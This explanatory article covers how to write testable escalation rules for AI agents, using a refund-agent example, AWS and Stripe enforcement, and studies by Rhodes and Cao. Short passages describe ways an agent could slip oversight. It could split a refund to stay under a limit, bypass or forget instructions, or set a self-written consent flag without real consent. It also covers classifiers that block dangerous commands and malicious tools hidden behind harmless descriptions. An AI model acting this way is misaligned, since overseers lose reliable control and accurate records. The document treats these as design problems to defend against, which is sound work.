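# Testable escalation rules for AI agents: explicit triggers and appeals to an agent's uncertainty

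## What an escalation rule does and what it means to test one

An escalation rule states when an AI agent must stop and hand a decision to a person. Businesses need such rules because they now let language models take actions, such as paying a refund, canceling a subscription, or running a command on a server. Some rules name conditions that anyone can look up, such as a refund above a set amount. Others tell the agent to escalate when it seems unsure. Although both kinds read naturally as instructions, it is easier to work out what the first kind will require before the agent goes live.

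An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools. The model itself only produces text, so to act, it writes a structured request that names a tool and the values to use, and ordinary software carries out the request. In *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a tutorial from Amazon Web Services, the tool processes refunds and takes one value, the amount in dollars. An agent also has plain-language instructions that set out its role and limits, and often a memory of earlier exchanges.

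Escalation means stopping between the model's request for an action and its execution, and passing the decision to a person, who may approve, refuse or change the action. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) points out that every tool call involves an implicit escalation decision, since an agent that makes the call has chosen not to ask. An agent with no escalation rule therefore still follows some pattern in whether it escalates, but nobody has written that pattern down.

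Whether an agent needs an escalation rule depends on how closely people supervise it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four levels of human involvement. At one end a person approves every action, and at the other a person only watches and perhaps audits later. Neither of these needs an escalation rule, but the levels in between do, because the agent works alone until it reaches certain steps, such as IMDA's example of "a payment above a predefined amount".

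Money limits of this kind are much older than software agents. Rijo (2026), in *Approval threshold*, traces them to the spending ceilings companies set for each role and to public procurement. A 1994 American law let federal officials make purchases of up to $2,500 without competitive quotes, and the limit is now $15,000. An escalation rule for an agent works the same way. It consists of one or more triggers, each a single condition that requires escalation when it holds. If a trigger depends on a quantity, its threshold is the value at which the condition starts to hold.

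### A refund agent under two rules

*trajectory-judge* (2026) uses an agent that answers an online shop's customers and pays refunds. Its instructions are to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm eligibility and then pay exactly the authorised amount. Suppose the shop's owner adds one of two escalation rules.

- Rule A: escalate if the refund exceeds $200, if the identity check has failed twice, or if the customer asks for a person.
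- Rule B: escalate if you seem unsure.

A customer writes that her coffee machine arrived cracked and asks for her $240 back. She passes the identity check on the first attempt, her photograph shows the crack, and she never asks to speak to a person.

Under Rule A the agent must escalate because the refund exceeds $200. The triggers are joined by "or", so the other two don't affect the result. A clerk with the rule and the order record would reach the same answer without having seen the agent at work.

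Rule B gives the clerk no basis for judging whether the agent should escalate the claim. The agent may well pay it because it looks routine, or it may note that the photograph is a little dark and pass the case to a colleague. Both responses are compatible with the rule, because its condition concerns the agent's state and not the refund. The wording also doesn't specify to whom the agent must seem unsure.

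Rule B is a blunt version of what some serious guidance recommends. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation* lists three grounds for bringing in a person: confidence below a threshold, high stakes, and no retries left. A program can count retries, much as it can count failed identity checks. Confidence is harder for a program to check, and AWS calls the whole decision one of judgement.

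The law is also beginning to address the least clear-cut part of Rule A, the customer who asks for a person. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that, from 1 January, businesses must try to connect Californians caught in a chatbot loop with a person within 15 minutes or call them back.

### Missed and needless escalation

An agent can make two kinds of escalation error. In a missed escalation, it acts when it should have escalated, and in a needless escalation, it escalates when it should have acted. "Should" here refers to what the shop's owner would want if they knew all the facts, which can differ from what the rule requires.

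An error can come from an agent that ignores its rule or from a rule that draws the line in the wrong place, and the two need quite different remedies. Under Rule A, the owner can tell which happened. If the agent sends the $240 coffee machine claim to a member of staff, who sees a plain case and pays it, the agent has obeyed the rule but the escalation was needless. If a swindler asks for $150, passes the identity check, and gets the money from the agent, the agent has again obeyed the rule but missed an escalation. If the agent had paid the swindler $240, it would have broken the rule as well. Under Rule B, the owner mostly can't tell which happened. When the agent pays a bad claim without asking, it may have been unsure and ignored the rule, or it may have been sure and mistaken.

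*Act or Escalate?* models a single person who delegates a task, spends labour when the agent escalates, and loses more when the agent acts wrongly. In a shop, these burdens fall on different people. After a missed escalation, the shop loses the money, and if an impostor made the claim, the real account holder has a problem too. A needless escalation takes a few minutes of a staff member's time and leaves the customer waiting, sometimes for a long time. Perrott, in *Human in the Loop approvals for Fin Procedures*, describes how Fin, the customer-service agent of the software company Intercom, pauses for a colleague's decision and answers no further messages from the customer until the colleague acts or a time limit runs out.

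Needless escalations also do less visible damage, because people who approve routine requests all day stop reading them. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session and slipped one plainly dangerous command in among the approval prompts. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was making the case for an automated alternative, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so the exact rates may not carry over to a refund desk, though the decline over a session seems likely to. If a tired reviewer approves a fraudulent $900 claim, the money is still lost, even though the agent was right to escalate and made neither of the two errors.

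### Testable, auditable and tunable

People who call a rule "clear" or "verifiable" often mean one of three things. A rule is testable if someone can say beforehand what it requires on a given input. It is auditable if records show afterwards whether the agent followed it. It is tunable if someone can change a setting and predict the effect.

The refund agent's input is the customer's request and the facts on file. To test Rule A, a tester first writes down some inputs and, beside each, the answer the rule requires.

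| Input | Rule A requires | Rule B requires |
|---|---|---|
| $240, identity confirmed, no request for a person | Escalation | Depends on the agent |
| $200 exactly, otherwise the same | No escalation | Depends on the agent |
| $40, identity check failed twice | Escalation | Depends on the agent |
| $40, identity confirmed, "let me talk to a person" | Escalation | Depends on the agent |

The middle column is an answer key, written before the agent runs. Running the agent is a separate step. IMDA advises organisations to test whether an agent asks for human approval when a procedure requires it, and to repeat each test because the same agent can respond differently to the same input. If the agent pays the $240 claim in three runs out of fifty, the owner has found three breaches of Rule A. These breaches show that the agent is unreliable, but the rule is still testable. Fifty runs under Rule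 B would also produce a tally, but the owner could not use the rule to identify which runs were wrong.

The owner could write an answer key for Rule B herself by marking the requests that ought to leave an agent unsure. This would test the agent, and for some risks it may be the best test available. But the key would come from her rather than the rule, and another owner could write a different one from the same five words.

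An answer key can also reveal mistakes in the rule before any agent is involved. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example refund rule in both English and code. The English version limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the code permits only amounts below 500, so they disagree about a refund of exactly $500. A quick reader could easily miss this, but testing 499, 500 and 501 would reveal it. A rule that triggers when an agent seems unsure has no such boundary value to test.

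A rule can have one of the three properties and lack another. Suppose the shop puts Rule A into code and keeps no records. The rule is testable but not auditable, because the owner can say in advance what happens to a $240 claim but can't show six months later that anyone reviewed it. Or suppose the agent must state its confidence in each decision as a percentage and escalate below 70%. If the system stores every percentage, the rule is auditable, because an auditor who finds a refund paid at 65% has found a breach. But the rule isn't testable from the request alone, because nobody reading the request beforehand could say which percentage the agent would give, and the agent might give a different one on a second run.

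A rule can be tuned only if it has a setting to adjust. A rule to escalate every refund to a card other than the one used for the purchase is testable, but it can only be on or off. Rule A can be tuned through its $200 threshold. If the owner raises it to $250, claims above $200 and up to $250 no longer need a person unless another trigger holds, and nothing else changes. She can count those claims in last month's records before making the change. Rijo describes a protocol for automated advertising purchases that allows a similar check, with modes that let an organisation see what a limit would block before enforcing it. The equivalent change to Rule B would be to replace "unsure" with "very unsure". That might halve the escalations or have no effect, and the owner would have to run the agent to find out.

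### Where a rule can live

The simplest place to put a rule is in the agent's instructions. The owner types Rule A or Rule B into the text that the model reads before each conversation, and the model applies it along with everything else it has to attend to. This takes a minute and allows any wording, but it relies on the agent to police itself. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA prefers that the surrounding system enforce human approval where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction.

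Code around the agent's tools can enforce a rule instead. AWS's tutorial places a checkpoint between the agent and the refund tool that permits only refunds under $1,000. The reader then tests it with a $500 request, which it allows, and a $2,000 request, which it refuses. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the check works the same way however the agent is built, because it runs outside the agent, and that the system logs each decision. The refusal only stops the call, so the shop still has to build the step that brings in a person to complete the escalation.

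The payments company Stripe supplies both halves in a product that shops can use today. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes rules that pause a sensitive action until a designated reviewer decides. By default, a refund needs approval when it comes through an agent-tagged key, a credential that identifies the caller as an agent. The account's administrator can narrow this to refunds above an amount she chooses. When the rule applies, the agent receives an error message and Stripe files a request for review. Approval completes the refund automatically, denial changes nothing, and a request that nobody approves expires after 14 days. An administrator who enters $200 has implemented Rule A's money trigger. She knows it will pause the refund on a $240 claim, she can change the amount, and a security history records each approval, denial and change to the rule. She could not enter Rule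 B, because code cannot test for "unsure" until someone replaces it with a quantity or a recorded fact, which would make it a different rule.

The remaining option is a classifier, a second model that inspects each action before it happens. Claude Code's auto mode uses one to find and block commands that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. In Anthropic's study, it stopped 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. That rate is useful, but it doesn't tell a user whether the classifier will block a particular command. IMDA recommends fixed rules for higher-risk actions, but says a model may work better for risks that take too many forms for fixed rules to cover, such as harmful content.

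A system can use more than one of these places. Claude Code counts the actions its classifier blocks and hands control back to the user after three in a row or twenty in a session. It also applies the user's explicit "deny" and "ask" rules before anything reaches the classifier. The customer-service agent in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) uses signals from the conversation to propose a handoff to a person, and fixed rules in code, which track earlier clarifications and handoff requests, determine whether it goes ahead. The refund shop could divide Rule A in a similar way. Stripe would enforce the $200 limit, the shop's own code would count failed identity checks, and a model would detect when a customer wants a person.

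## What makes a condition checkable

Code can settle two of Rule A's triggers, but the one about a customer who wants a person needs something that can understand language. This would be true whichever agent the shop used, because the difference is in the conditions. A condition is checkable if a fixed procedure can settle it using only facts from attested fields, which are entries that the surrounding system produces and the agent cannot write or change. Anyone who follows the procedure on the same facts must get the same answer without interpreting anything. A condition that someone has to interpret or weigh before settling it is a judgement condition.

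The count of failed identity checks meets both requirements, because the shop's login service adds one to a counter at each failure and a line of code compares the counter with two. A customer's wish for a person meets only one. The chat system stores her message where the agent can't alter it, but no fixed procedure can settle whether "is anyone actually there?" is a request for a person. The shop could add a button marked "talk to a person" and base the trigger on clicks. That trigger would be checkable, but it would miss customers who type their request instead.

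Rhodes (2026) points out in *Not Self-Decidable* that a checkable condition can be tedious to settle, while a judgement condition can be obvious to anyone who reads it. Adding up a customer's refunds over three years is tedious but needs no interpretation. A message like "Get me a human being" takes only a second to understand, but someone or something still has to interpret it.

### Verifiable requirements and legal rules

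Software engineers have long asked for something similar, which they call a verifiable requirement. Bail (2008), in *Correlation of Types of Requirements to Verification Methods*, summarises the definition from a 1993 standard by the engineering body IEEE, which says there must be a finite, cost-effective process for showing that the software meets the requirement. Meyer, in *The charming naïveté of an IEEE standard*, quotes the 1998 edition's examples of unverifiable requirements, which include "works well" and "shall usually happen". NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement* has a longer list of words to avoid, including "adequate", "sufficient", "safe" and "appropriate", which would rule out an instruction to escalate "when appropriate". According to the *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023) from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), such words are a problem because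 several objective observers can each read the requirement differently.

The IEEE standard also classed "the program shall never enter an infinite loop" as unverifiable, on the ground that nobody could test it. Meyer calls this a mistake. Nobody can exhaustively test even a trivial requirement, because there are always more inputs, but a programmer can often read a loop and prove that it ends. Likewise, a tester can't try every refund amount, but anyone who reads the trigger "amount greater than 200" knows the result for all of them.

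A verifiable requirement describes a whole system, however, while a trigger has to hold or not hold in a single case. For example, the IEEE standard's example of good practice requires output within 20 seconds of an event 60% of the time, and within 30 seconds every time. A tester can estimate the 60% over many events, given some statistical assumptions, but no single event can meet or break it. A condition of that kind can't work as a trigger, because the agent has to determine whether the trigger applies to the refund it is handling. These definitions also don't require the records to come from outside the system under test, which matters a good deal when that system is an agent that can write to its own records.

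Lawyers draw a related distinction between rules and standards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, describes a rule as a command whose content is set before anyone acts, and a standard as one whose content is set afterwards, when an adjudicator applies it to what somebody did. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. Rules typically take more work to create, because someone has to decide their content in advance. Standards take more work to use, both for the people deciding how to act and for whoever later judges them.

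Writing a rule takes work once, while a standard has to be interpreted in every case, so rules save more work as cases multiply. Suppose the shop's owner spends ten hours studying old claims before she settles on a $200 limit, and that a member of staff needs three minutes to judge a claim without one. The limit makes up for those ten hours after 200 claims, or about a week in a shop with a thousand refund requests a month. For a kind of dispute that comes up twice a year, ten hours of study would take far longer than telling staff to "ask the manager if it looks serious" and letting them judge each case.

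Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act in line with a command when they can cheaply find out how it applies to what they plan to do. The parallel with agents is loose, since an agent doesn't pay for legal advice, but the shop's owner is in a similar position when she tries to predict what her agent must do.

Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats how precise a command is and when it becomes precise as separate questions. People who complain that rules are crude are therefore often objecting to short rules. The shop could set its limit at $200 for most goods, $400 for large appliances and zero for gift cards. That rule takes longer to write, but every part of it is still checkable.

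### Five conditions put to the test

Checking for "a refund of more than $200" takes a single comparison, but choosing the record to check takes more thought. The agent writes the amount in its own request, so strictly speaking that amount isn't an attested field. This does little harm by itself, because the payment system pays exactly what the request asks for, and an agent that understated the refund would pay less. But the agent could refund the $240 coffee machine in two payments of $120, and neither would exceed the limit. A sound check adds the new request to the total that the payment system has already recorded against the order.

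Rhodes imagines a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest "within three business days" and describes checking the timing as arithmetic on two timestamps. The firm also needs a calendar of public holidays and a decision about whether the day of discovery counts. Explicit wording often leaves such gaps. Once the firm has settled both, a program can check whether the deadline was met. The time of sending should come from the mail server, not from the agent's note that it sent the letter.

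Whether the conflict is "material" is a judgement condition. Rhodes warns that if the firm uses code to check it anyway, the code will pass every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and the firm will have certified something nobody assessed. The firm could instead define a material conflict as a holding of more than 1% in the company concerned, which a program could look up in a share register. In Kaplow's terms, this would turn a standard into a rule. The rule would exclude a holding of 0.9%, even though it may matter a great deal to a particular adviser.

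"An unusual request" is also a judgement condition, and replacing it with a statistical threshold changes which requests get escalated. The shop could escalate any claim that would fall in the top 1% of the past year's claims by amount. That condition is checkable, because it is a fixed procedure and the payment system keeps the figures. But suppose a customer changes her delivery address, reports a $30 parcel missing an hour later and wants the refund on a different card. Any clerk would find that odd, but the top-1% trigger would not escalate it.

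The consent flag is the most instructive of the five because it looks mechanical. Rhodes found a rule that forbids a deployed credit agent to set a field called customer_consent_logged to true without the customer's explicit consent. Looking up the field is a fixed procedure, but it can't show whether the customer consented, because the agent itself writes the field. The bank could fix this by having its web form log the consent when the customer ticks a box, in a record the agent can't change.

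An attested field can still be wrong. The order database may hold an old price, and a customer may upload a photograph of someone else's broken machine. Attestation only ensures that the agent did not write the evidence about its own conduct.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) applies the same suspicion to the tools an agent uses. It treats a supplier's description of a tool as untrusted, because a malicious tool can keep a harmless description. The system runs the tool, observes which files it reads and which connections it opens, and turns these observations into facts for fixed rules. One sample rule refuses any tool that both runs system commands and has network access. In a test of 16 tools, half of them malicious versions that kept the original descriptions, the fixed rules classified 88% correctly when they could use observed behaviour as well as the descriptions. In a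 separate test of 20 scenarios, the fixed rules, a scoring program and a language model received the same structured facts, and each judged every scenario correctly. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest that when the facts are good, it may matter less what applies the rule.

### Asking models to sort the conditions

A shop owner with three triggers can work out for herself which ones a program can check. This is harder for a bank, because regulators write many of its rules and nobody has sorted them in advance. Rhodes cites a count of more than a million binding restrictions in American federal regulations. A bank may well ask a language model to do the sorting, and Rhodes set out to measure whether models can do it.

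A model can misclassify a condition in two ways. It under-claims when it calls a checkable condition a matter of judgement. This wastes money, because a model then has to work out what a line of code would have settled, but the waste shows up on the bill. It over-claims when it calls a condition checkable that actually needs judgement. This error is hard to notice, because the program returns a verdict that looks like any other and the case never reaches anyone who could have weighed it.

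The study used 832 conditions:

- 175 from the EU's AI Act and 56 from guidance by FINRA, which oversees American brokers
- 73 from the rules of the credit agent
- 328 that were synthetic and came with known answers
- 200 clear cases, of which 120 were instructions that a program can verify by design and 80 were open-ended tasks that only a judge can mark

Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus from Anthropic, GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Llama 3.1 from Meta each labelled every condition. The models received one condition at a time and had to answer "decidable" (Rhodes's word for checkable) or "judgement", with no hedging. Four versions of the instructions and two methods of rewording produced about 22,000 labels in total.

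Rhodes measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two labellers would reach by luck. Let p_o be the share of conditions on which they agree. Let p_e be the share on which they would agree if each handed out the same number of "checkable" labels at random. Then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Of the 231 conditions from regulatory text (the AI Act and FINRA), GPT-4o labelled 41 checkable and Llama labelled 145. Both labelled the same 39 conditions checkable and the same 84 judgement, so they agreed on 123 of 231, or 53.2%. Random labelling with the same totals would agree on 41.8% on average. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore 0.114 divided by 0.582, or about 0.20.

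That was the worst pair on regulatory text, where the best pair scored 0.50. On the clear cases every pair scored between 0.92 and 0.99, so the models can evidently draw the distinction when a case isn't borderline. But regulators write many borderline conditions, and the four models failed to agree unanimously on 65% of those from the AI Act and 52% of those from FINRA.

The kappa of 0.20 overstates the disagreement between the two models. Of the 41 conditions that GPT-4o called checkable, 39 were also on Llama's list. Even if all 41 had been, kappa would have risen only to 0.23, because Llama's list was so much longer. Rhodes acknowledges this effect and concludes that the models differ mainly in their threshold for calling a condition checkable. That difference still matters to a bank that has to choose one of them.

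The error rates show why picking one is hard.

| Model | Over-claims, regulatory text | Under-claims, regulatory text | Over-claims, agent rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 | 37% | 24% | 46% |

GPT-4o almost never sent a judgement condition to code on regulatory text, but on the credit agent's rules it made this mistake more often than any of the other three models. The other three also made it more often than they had on regulatory text. Rhodes's explanation is that rules for agents read like descriptions of a database. A condition that names a field such as customer_consent_logged looks like a lookup, and all the models misclassified it as one. Kappa on these rules was somewhat higher, at 0.38 to 0.64, partly because the models were making the same mistake.

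Some of the labels were also unstable. When a fixed template put neutral wording around the conditions, Opus changed its answer on 33% of the contested ones, compared with 5% of those on which the panel had agreed. GPT-4o changed its answer on 44% and 7%, respectively. Sonnet and Llama showed no clear difference under the templates.

For the agent rules, the direction of the shift looks more reliable than its size. The results cover one deployed agent and only 24 judgement conditions, so the uncertainty range around each estimate spans roughly 35 percentage points. The reference labels came from the rule set's own record of how to grade each rule, and Rhodes counted 20 mixed rules as judgement. If those 20 count as checkable instead, only four judgement conditions remain, though GPT-4o still over-claims most and Opus least.

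The models are also old. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, so we don't know whether the strongest models of late 2026 make the same mistake. Rhodes also tested a model trained to reason before it answers, and it over-claimed on 92% of the judgement conditions in the agent's rules. But that model was small, with 14 billion parameters, so its result doesn't show how the strongest models would do either.

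### Writing the check and then attacking it

Rhodes proposes testing a program meant to check a condition instead of relying on models' statements about the condition. The procedure, called COVER, works as follows.

1. Nomination. Several models label the condition independently, and it is nominated only if all of them call it checkable.
2. Writing the check. A model turns the condition into named slots for facts and a rule in code that combines them. For the disclosure deadline, the slots would be the date of discovery and the date of sending, and the rule would count the business days between them.
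3. Structure. The check fails if it merely hands the question back. "The disclosure is adequate if the adequacy slot is true" is code in form only.
4. Grounding. Enough of the slots must draw on attested fields. The consent flag fails here, whatever the models said about it.
5. Sensitivity. Changing the value in some slot must change the result on at least one record, since a check that always passes is not checking anything.
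6. Invariance. When a program rewords the record without changing its facts, the result should stay the same.

If a condition's check fails any test, crashes, or can't find a field it needs, the condition goes to a judge, which in this study is another language model. A broken check therefore adds a model call but doesn't let a violation through.

Precision is the share of admitted conditions that are checkable, and coverage is the share of checkable conditions that are admitted. On regulatory text, nomination alone admitted 33 conditions and got one wrong, for a precision of 97.0%. Its coverage was only 20.9%, which left about four-fifths of the checkable conditions to a judge. The high precision depended on the models leaning in opposite directions, so that a cautious model could reject conditions that a permissive one wrongly accepted. On the agent's rules, where the models leaned the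 same way, nomination admitted 41 conditions and got seven wrong, for a precision of 82.9% and a coverage of 69%. Admitting all 73 conditions without any test would have given a precision of 67%.

Rhodes ran the later tests on these agent rules, using 36 synthetic records of agent activity. The tests rejected five of the seven wrong nominations. They admitted 20 conditions, three of them wrongly, for a precision of 85.0% and, by the same reference labels, a coverage of about 35%. The third mistake presumably came from a condition that not all the models had nominated. The written algorithm tries those too if there is budget left, although the paper's diagram sends them straight to a judge. Compared with nomination alone, the tests halved coverage and raised precision by two points, but the sample is far too small to show a difference of that size. Rhodes had aimed for higher precision than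 nomination at similar coverage, and reports that the procedure did not achieve this.

The slots are the main weakness, because a model fills them by reading the record. One check had a slot for whether the agent had given advice on restructuring a debt. The code around that slot is fixed, but the model makes the whole judgement when it fills the slot. Rewording the record doesn't expose this, since the model reads the slot the same way each time. Rhodes then had a model fill every slot five times and checked whether its answers varied. On the 20 conditions that reached this stage, this variation separated checkable conditions from judgement conditions no better than chance. A check can also pass every test and still cover only part of its condition, as did one that covered a single clause of a three-clause obligation.

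The grounding test is probably the most useful part of this for someone who writes her own escalation rules. She can apply it without a panel of models or any statistics, by listing the fields her triggers read, noting which component writes each one, and crossing out every field the agent can write.

### Agreement and correctness

A serious objection to explicit conditions in general is that they may lead people to agree on a wrong answer, and a team that sees everyone agree may stop looking for mistakes. Rhodes has the most direct evidence for this, from an attempt to rule out a flaw in the study itself.

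The worry was that the models had disagreed only because their instructions were vague. Rhodes wrote a longer version with a four-step procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples. Rhodes decided in advance that the worry would be justified if the share of contested conditions fell by more than five points on any of the real rule sets. The share fell from 65% to 34% on the AI Act and from 52% to 32% on FINRA. It stayed at 33% on the agent's rules, where 12 conditions became contested and 12 others stopped being contested.

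With the longer instructions, the models agreed unanimously on 71 conditions from regulatory text that they had disagreed on before. They were right on 57.7% of these, compared with 88.8% of the conditions they had agreed on without the longer instructions.

That comparison makes the objection look stronger than it is, because the 71 conditions were selected as hard cases and the others were easier. A fairer comparison uses the models' earlier results on the same 71 conditions. Their majority vote under the short instructions was right 49.3% of the time, so the explicit version improved accuracy by about eight points, or six conditions. This was still a poor result, because 74.6% of the 71 were checkable according to the reference labels, and labeling every condition "checkable" would have been much more accurate.

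Of the 30 remaining errors, 29 were under-claims. The longer instructions had made the models more cautious, which wastes money but sends almost nothing to code that doesn't belong there. The choice of examples also mattered, and whoever picks them for a policy has more influence than the policy is likely to show. When Rhodes replaced the eight worked examples with eight equally correct ones and changed nothing else, the new consensus was right 75.9% of the time.

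All these percentages depend on the reference labels, and a language model produced the labels for regulatory text, so the results are less certain than the precise figures suggest. Rhodes considers whether that model might share the intuitions of the other four, but rejects the idea because the model would then have to call too many conditions checkable. Llama and Sonnet both tended to do that on the same text. If the labelling model did too, some of the 29 under-claims were correct answers, and the explicit instructions did better than the score shows.

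A human check helps only a little. One person sorted 53 FINRA rules without seeing the models' answers. Kappa between the models was 0.34 to 0.48, in line with the main result, but this time all the models leaned towards caution. The person put 20 of the 53 rules on the checkable side, a much smaller share than the 153 of 231 in the model's labels. Part of that gap is expected because these were whole rules, which are more likely to contain a judgement somewhere. The comparison doesn't show which labels were right.

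Another experiment also supports the distinction between agreement and correctness. Before settling on the four tests, Rhodes tried accepting a written check whenever it matched the verdicts of a reference judge, again a language model. Of 173 conditions from the AI Act, 43 had checks that matched perfectly on the trial cases, and 79.1% of those conditions were checkable. But on 16 of the 43, the judge had given the same verdict every time, so a check could match it without distinguishing between cases. Among the other 27, 66.7% were checkable, only slightly higher than the 62.2% among all conditions on which the judge's verdict varied. Matching the judge showed that a check could reproduce its verdicts, but gave almost no evidence about whether the condition needed a judge.

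Rhodes also cites psychiatry as a precedent, arguing that more explicit diagnostic criteria brought the field agreement without validity. The figures quoted don't quite fit this account, because agreement was low for some diagnoses despite the explicit criteria. In field trials of the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, kappa (a measure of agreement) was between 0.20 and 0.39 for six diagnoses and below 0.20 for three.

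The objection applies to escalation rules in a somewhat different form. Rhodes varied the instructions for sorting conditions, but nobody needs instructions to see that $240 is more than $200. People could still all agree that $200 is a sensible limit and be wrong. INCOSE calls a requirement verifiable if its wording lets someone show whether a system meets it, and correct if it accurately represents the need behind it. A $200 limit may be verifiable but incorrect, for example if it sends staff a hundred harmless claims a week.

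INCOSE also holds that a requirement can't be correct unless it is verifiable, which seems too strong for escalation. "Escalate if the customer seems to be in danger" fails every test of a checkable condition, yet it is exactly what the shop wants. A list of fields and thresholds would probably match that intent less closely.

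## Explicit wording that allows several readings

A rule can avoid vague words and still not settle what an agent must do. Rule A requires escalation "if the refund exceeds $200". The words "exceeds" and "$200" are clear, but the shop's owner didn't specify what counts as one refund. She might mean the money refunded for one item, for one order, or to one customer in a day.

| Claim | Limit per item | Limit per order | Limit per day |
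|---|---|---|---|
| A $240 coffee machine | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate |
| A $150 grinder and a $90 kettle from one order, on the same day | Pay | Escalate | Escalate |
| The same grinder on Monday and the kettle on Tuesday | Pay | Escalate | Pay |
| Two $150 grinders from separate orders, on the same day | Pay | Pay | Escalate |

Every reading gives the same answer for the coffee machine, so testing only claims for single items would never reveal the ambiguity. The payment system records every total involved, so all three limits can be checked, but the owner hasn't chosen one.

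Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish ambiguity, where a term has several separate meanings, from vagueness, where a single meaning has an unclear boundary. "Refund" in Rule A is ambiguous, while "unusual" is mostly vague. They warn that a language model often settles on one meaning of an ambiguous term without showing that other meanings were possible. An agent that applies the limit per item will refund both the grinder and the kettle, and its reply to the customer will look normal.

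Contracts have long had this problem. *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* (Hall and Paschal, 2026) begins with a Liverpool merchant who agreed in 1863 to sell 125 bales of cotton due to arrive from Bombay on a ship called the Peerless. Two ships of that name made the voyage, about two months apart, and the buyer and seller had different ones in mind.

### Where the text runs out

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) sorts gaps in written policies into five categories. Two of them are forms of silence, so Rule A can combine them and use only four.

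In the simplest case, the rule doesn't mention the situation. If the customer with the cracked coffee machine wants a new one instead of her $240 back, Rule A doesn't apply because it covers only refunds, even though the shop loses about as much either way. A rule can also cover a topic but omit an edge case, such as a $195 refund plus $12 for return postage.

Clear instructions can also conflict. Suppose the owner has separately told the agent to refund lost parcels at once, without involving staff. When a $300 parcel goes missing, the agent can't follow both that instruction and Rule A, which requires a person to be involved.

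An undefined precondition is harder to spot because the wording seems complete. Rule A requires escalation after two failed identity checks, but it leaves undefined whether a login page timeout counts as a failure, or whether a postcode mistyped on Monday and again on Friday counts as two. A counter in the login service gives a definite number in each case, but only because a programmer decided what adds to it and when it resets.

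Finally, the text may leave unclear how two clauses combine. Suppose Rule A's limit applies per order, and the agent may split an order in two when a customer wants separate deliveries. It could split a $240 order and refund each half. The instructions allow each step, but they don't specify whether the agent may split an order to get around the refund limit.

### An audit of two customer-service policies

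Cao looked for such gaps in τ²-bench, which tests a language model as a customer-service agent for a simulated customer. Its airline domain has 50 tasks and its retail domain has 114. Each domain has its own written policy, and each task has one answer key.

Before looking at any agent's behaviour, Cao went through both policies clause by clause with some help from AI. Cao checked whether each clause covered the situation, settled its edge cases, fit with the other clauses and relied on anything unstated. This audit found 17 gaps, 15 of them in the airline policy. One was in the airline's escalation rule, which tells the agent to transfer requests it cannot handle. That could mean only requests that are impossible, or also requests that the policy forbids. None of the gaps was a conflict between clauses, as Cao traced the only apparent conflict to a mistake in the answer key.

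GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 then attempted every task four times, for 1,968 runs in all. Five of the gaps affected seven airline tasks. The models succeeded in 37% of runs on those tasks, compared with 51% on the other airline tasks.

Results were also less consistent on the affected tasks. For each model and task, Cao calculated the variance of the four results, which is 0 if all four agree and 0.25 if they split evenly. The variance averaged 0.110 on the affected tasks and 0.068 on the rest, a ratio of 1.62. Models vary between runs even when a policy is clear, so the difference between the two averages matters more here than either average alone.

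One clause caused trouble in two tasks. It lets the agent offer a certificate for a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". GPT-5 mostly took this to mean that a customer who kept her flights couldn't have a certificate, but the answer key included one. In one run, GPT-5 changed the flights first and then issued a certificate for $150, the amount in the key. It scored zero because the flights were unchanged in the key. No model passed that task in 12 attempts.

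Some of the failures on the affected tasks had nothing to do with wording. Seven of Kimi's runs ended in tool errors or missing data, and Mistral twice accepted a customer's false claim of gold membership. Excluding Kimi's seven runs would raise the 37% to 40%, though the other tasks may include similar runs. Most of the gap came from GPT-5, which did 32 percentage points worse on the affected tasks, while the other two models did about five points worse. Cao argues that if the tasks were simply harder, the strongest model would have lost the least. That is reasonable, but with only seven tasks, the result depends heavily on which reading the answer key happened to use.

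Not everyone would call the certificate clause ambiguous. A Princeton page titled *Benchmark* describes a cleaned-up version of the original airline test that keeps 26 of the 50 tasks. It lists certificates issued "without required preconditions" among the errors in the old answer key. A later revision of τ²-bench also uses the stricter reading. Cao replies that a trained annotator wouldn't have misread a clear clause, but this seems too strong, since trained people often misread clear clauses. The dispute hardly matters to someone writing a rule, because it is probably worth adding a sentence to any clause that a careful reader got wrong.

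In the retail domain, Cao found two gaps in the policy but no tasks affected by them. The policy allows the agent to modify an order only once but doesn't specify whether a failed attempt counts. It also doesn't specify whether a customer can return a modified order. Neither gap led the agents to behave differently, because modifying an order changes its status and the software then rejects further changes.

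Code could resolve the ambiguity in Rule A in the same way, but the programmer would then be the one choosing the reading, and the owner might not learn which one until a refund went wrong.

Cao suggests that gaps affect behaviour when a policy is too complex for the tools to enforce. The retail policy is simpler than the airline's, with 13 "if" clauses against 24, and its tools make more checks, 32 against 18. Either difference could explain the result, and comparing only these two domains can't separate their effects. A better test would change one and hold the other fixed, for example by adding checks to the airline's tools without changing its policy.

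### Correcting the answer or amending the clause

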